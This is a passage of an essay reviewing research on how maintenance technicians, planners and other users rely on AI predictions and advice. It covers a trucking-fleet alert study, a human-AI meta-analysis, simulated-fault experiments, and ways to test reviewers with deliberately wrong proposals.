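The closest evidence from maintenance itself is *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024), which studied which engine repairs several hundred technicians at a large American trucking fleet chose to do before and after the fleet bought a tool that predicts breakdowns. Each truck produces about ten fault codes a day, so a technician with 45 trucks would face about 450. Technicians say an extremely high share of these codes are false positives. The tool condenses the same data into alerts, and about 40% of trucks have at least one alert in a given month.

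High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of breakdowns and appeared in 2.3% of the truck-weeks without a breakdown. About 1.7% of truck-weeks in the later period had a breakdown. These rates imply that a breakdown followed about 14% of the high-severity alerts, close to the 15% in the pump example. The true share of justified alerts is probably higher, because repairs will have prevented some breakdowns.

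Technicians repaired the engine in the same week as 36.6% of high-severity alerts, whereas they made repairs in 10.5% of all truck-weeks. Part of that difference would have existed without the alerts, since technicians responded to the same patterns in the raw data before the tool arrived. Harris and Yellen estimate that the alerts themselves raised the chance of a repair by 18 percentage points.

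The response rate can't show whether technicians relied too little on the tool or used their discretion well when they did not act on the other 63% of alerts. The tool has no data on the price of parts or the space in the workshop, which technicians know. According to Harris and Yellen's model, technicians in the later period needed a breakdown risk of about 11.5% on average before a repair was worthwhile, and this threshold varied widely from case to case. A 14% risk would justify a repair in some weeks and not in others.

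To separate the two, Harris and Yellen inferred the technicians' beliefs about risk from their repair decisions. They scored these beliefs by AUC, the probability that a random truck-week with a breakdown is ranked as riskier than a random one without, where guessing scores 0.5. The technicians' score rose from 0.598 before the tool to 0.704 with it, while a model that used all the data reached 0.779. This is good evidence that the alerts improved their judgement, although it assumes that the model used to infer their beliefs describes their choices correctly.

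Repairs and breakdowns were about as frequent after the tool arrived as before. Harris and Yellen attribute this to higher repair costs in the later period, which fell during the pandemic, when parts were scarce. In a simulation that holds costs constant, they estimate savings of $240 to $480 per truck per year, all from fewer unnecessary repairs. They conclude that the absence of an alert was even more useful than an alert. This is plausible for a truck with a worrying fault code that the tool doesn't confirm. But across the whole fleet, the absence of a high-severity alert lowers the weekly risk of a breakdown only from about 1.7% to 1.4%, because nearly four-fifths of breakdowns came without one. The fleet also didn't choose at random which technicians got the tool, so the savings remain a model's estimate.

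### When the agent is better than its reviewer

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23). In tasks where people chose between set options, as a planner does, the difference from the better of people or AI alone was −0.27.

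The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the outcome worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
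| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The Siemens workers without heatmaps scored seven points below the AI alone, which fits the less favourable pattern. Workers with heatmaps scored slightly above the AI alone.

A plant could apply this separately to each failure mode. If technicians diagnose seal leaks better than the agent, requiring their approval should improve those decisions. If the agent recognises early bearing wear better, a planner who overrides it on instinct will probably make decisions worse. She should instead focus on information the agent can't access, such as a planned load change.

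The meta-analysis does not justify removing human approval altogether. It covers experiments published up to June 2023, few of which resemble maintenance, and their results varied greatly. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she stops an action that would cut off cooling.

### Experiments with simulated faults

*DiagnosticIQ* tested what practitioners know, but few experiments observe people using AI advice to find a fault. *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) describes one in which 45 students without relevant experience had to find and replace faulty components in a model of a circuit. The circuit surrounds a proximity switch that detects whether a machine tool's door is closed, and four of its nine components were faulty. One group followed a fault tree, a fixed sequence of checks. Another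 saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each component had failed, and a third, recruited later, had no aid.

| Aid | Average time | Components checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 seconds | 6.6 |
| Fault tree | 477 seconds | 8.2 |
| AI probabilities | 563 seconds | 8.1 |

The AI group was the slowest, but the researchers had assigned the AI's probabilities at random. Following the resulting order took eight checks to find all four faults, the same as the average for checking the nine components in random order. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of a good diagnostic model. The students without an aid needed fewer checks, which suggests that people follow a machine's order of work even when it is no better than random. Unnecessary replacements did not differ significantly between the groups.

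In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures. All had the written procedures on screen, and one group also received AI suggestions with the probable cause and a control setting. The study reports that this group perceived less workload and had greater situation awareness, meaning a better grasp of what the plant was doing. A companion paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), also reports less workload, along with better performance, but warns that situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the suggestions.

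The two papers thus disagree about situation awareness, which matters because an operator who has lost track of the plant is less likely to notice a wrong suggestion. The experiment couldn't test this directly because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as optimal and scored operators partly by how closely they followed them. Under that scoring, an operator could hardly rely on the AI too much.

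### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations are the most common remedy for over-reliance, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems with and without explanations. Their result averages over very different kinds of explanation, so it doesn't contradict the gain at Siemens. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that long written explanations supporting the AI's answer increase over-reliance, because people believe plausible text without checking it. The paper proposes showing such explanations only when the user's trust is low, which might reduce under-reliance without increasing over-reliance.

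In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users valued explanations of the AI's scheduling advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. A maintenance planner could similarly read the agent's rationale instead of the vibration chart. The most useful explanation for her probably points to evidence she can check, such as water under the seal.

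Showing the AI's confidence also made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. All the Siemens workers saw a confidence score from 0 to 100, and without the heatmap they still followed 13.6% of the wrong advice. A probability can help only if it is calibrated and the planner knows which risk justifies a repair. Displaying too many probabilities also adds mental load. The proximity-switch study estimates that showing two options instead of nine would cut this load by 15%, though the figure comes from a model of the interface, not a test with people.

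### Judging first, approving less and keeping in practice

A plant could require the technician to record a diagnosis before the agent's advice appears. None of the factory or maintenance studies above tested this, so its effect on pump repairs is unknown. It would at least help separate mistakes caused by the advice from mistakes the technician had already made. If a technician follows 11 of 20 wrong proposals, but her first diagnosis was already the same mistake in five of those 11 cases, the advice misled her in only six. The other five suggest that she needs training in diagnosis. Recording a diagnosis takes extra time in every case, which is easier to justify for a weekly review than for an overheating bearing.

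There is little direct evidence on limiting the number of approvals. The Siemens workers remained accurate over 200 decisions in one sitting, but this took only about 17 minutes. The experiment doesn't show how accurate they would have been after six months in which nearly every proposal was right. A related idea is to divide the work in advance, so that the AI handles some parts alone and people handle the rest. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis did this, and the average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The main argument for fewer approvals is therefore that a planner who doesn't have to approve cheap and reversible actions has more time for the ones that could stop the cooling.

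Evidence from medicine supports CISA's warning that reliance on AI erodes skills. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies found fewer abnormalities once they no longer had it. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the drop, and the finding doesn't prove that regular practice would prevent it. But having technicians diagnose, say, one pump in ten without the agent would take little effort. It would also show how accurate they are alone, which managers need to know before deciding whose judgement should prevail.

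Experience seems to help people resist bad advice. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diseases in which non-experts tended to accept wrong AI diagnoses, while clinicians more often recognised the mistakes. The meta-analysis found no significant effect of participant type, so expertise does not guarantee that people will use advice well. Still, a night operator with no experience of repairing pumps may be a poor choice to approve a bearing diagnosis.

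### Measuring the reviewer instead of asking her

Questionnaires can't show whether approval works. In the nurse-scheduling study, people who found the AI easier to understand said they trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71), and four participants linked the explanations to greater willingness to act on the advice, but the number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly. An increase would have been an improvement only if the additional suggestions were correct.

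A better test includes advice known to be wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation with unsafe recommendations, such as giving much more of a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The researchers aimed to measure whether clinicians would reject such advice or ask a senior colleague, and how much the advice changed the doses they chose.

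A plant can do the same in a copy of its CMMS, where no crew will act on the result. If the agent is normally wrong in one case in ten, the test could keep that rate by mixing 20 wrong proposals with 180 correct ones, because a planner who expects many errors will check more carefully than she does at work. The plant can then measure over-reliance by counting the wrong proposals she accepts, and under-reliance by counting the correct ones she rejects. Twenty wrong proposals give only a rough estimate. If she catches ten of them, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the plant should repeat the test and combine the results.
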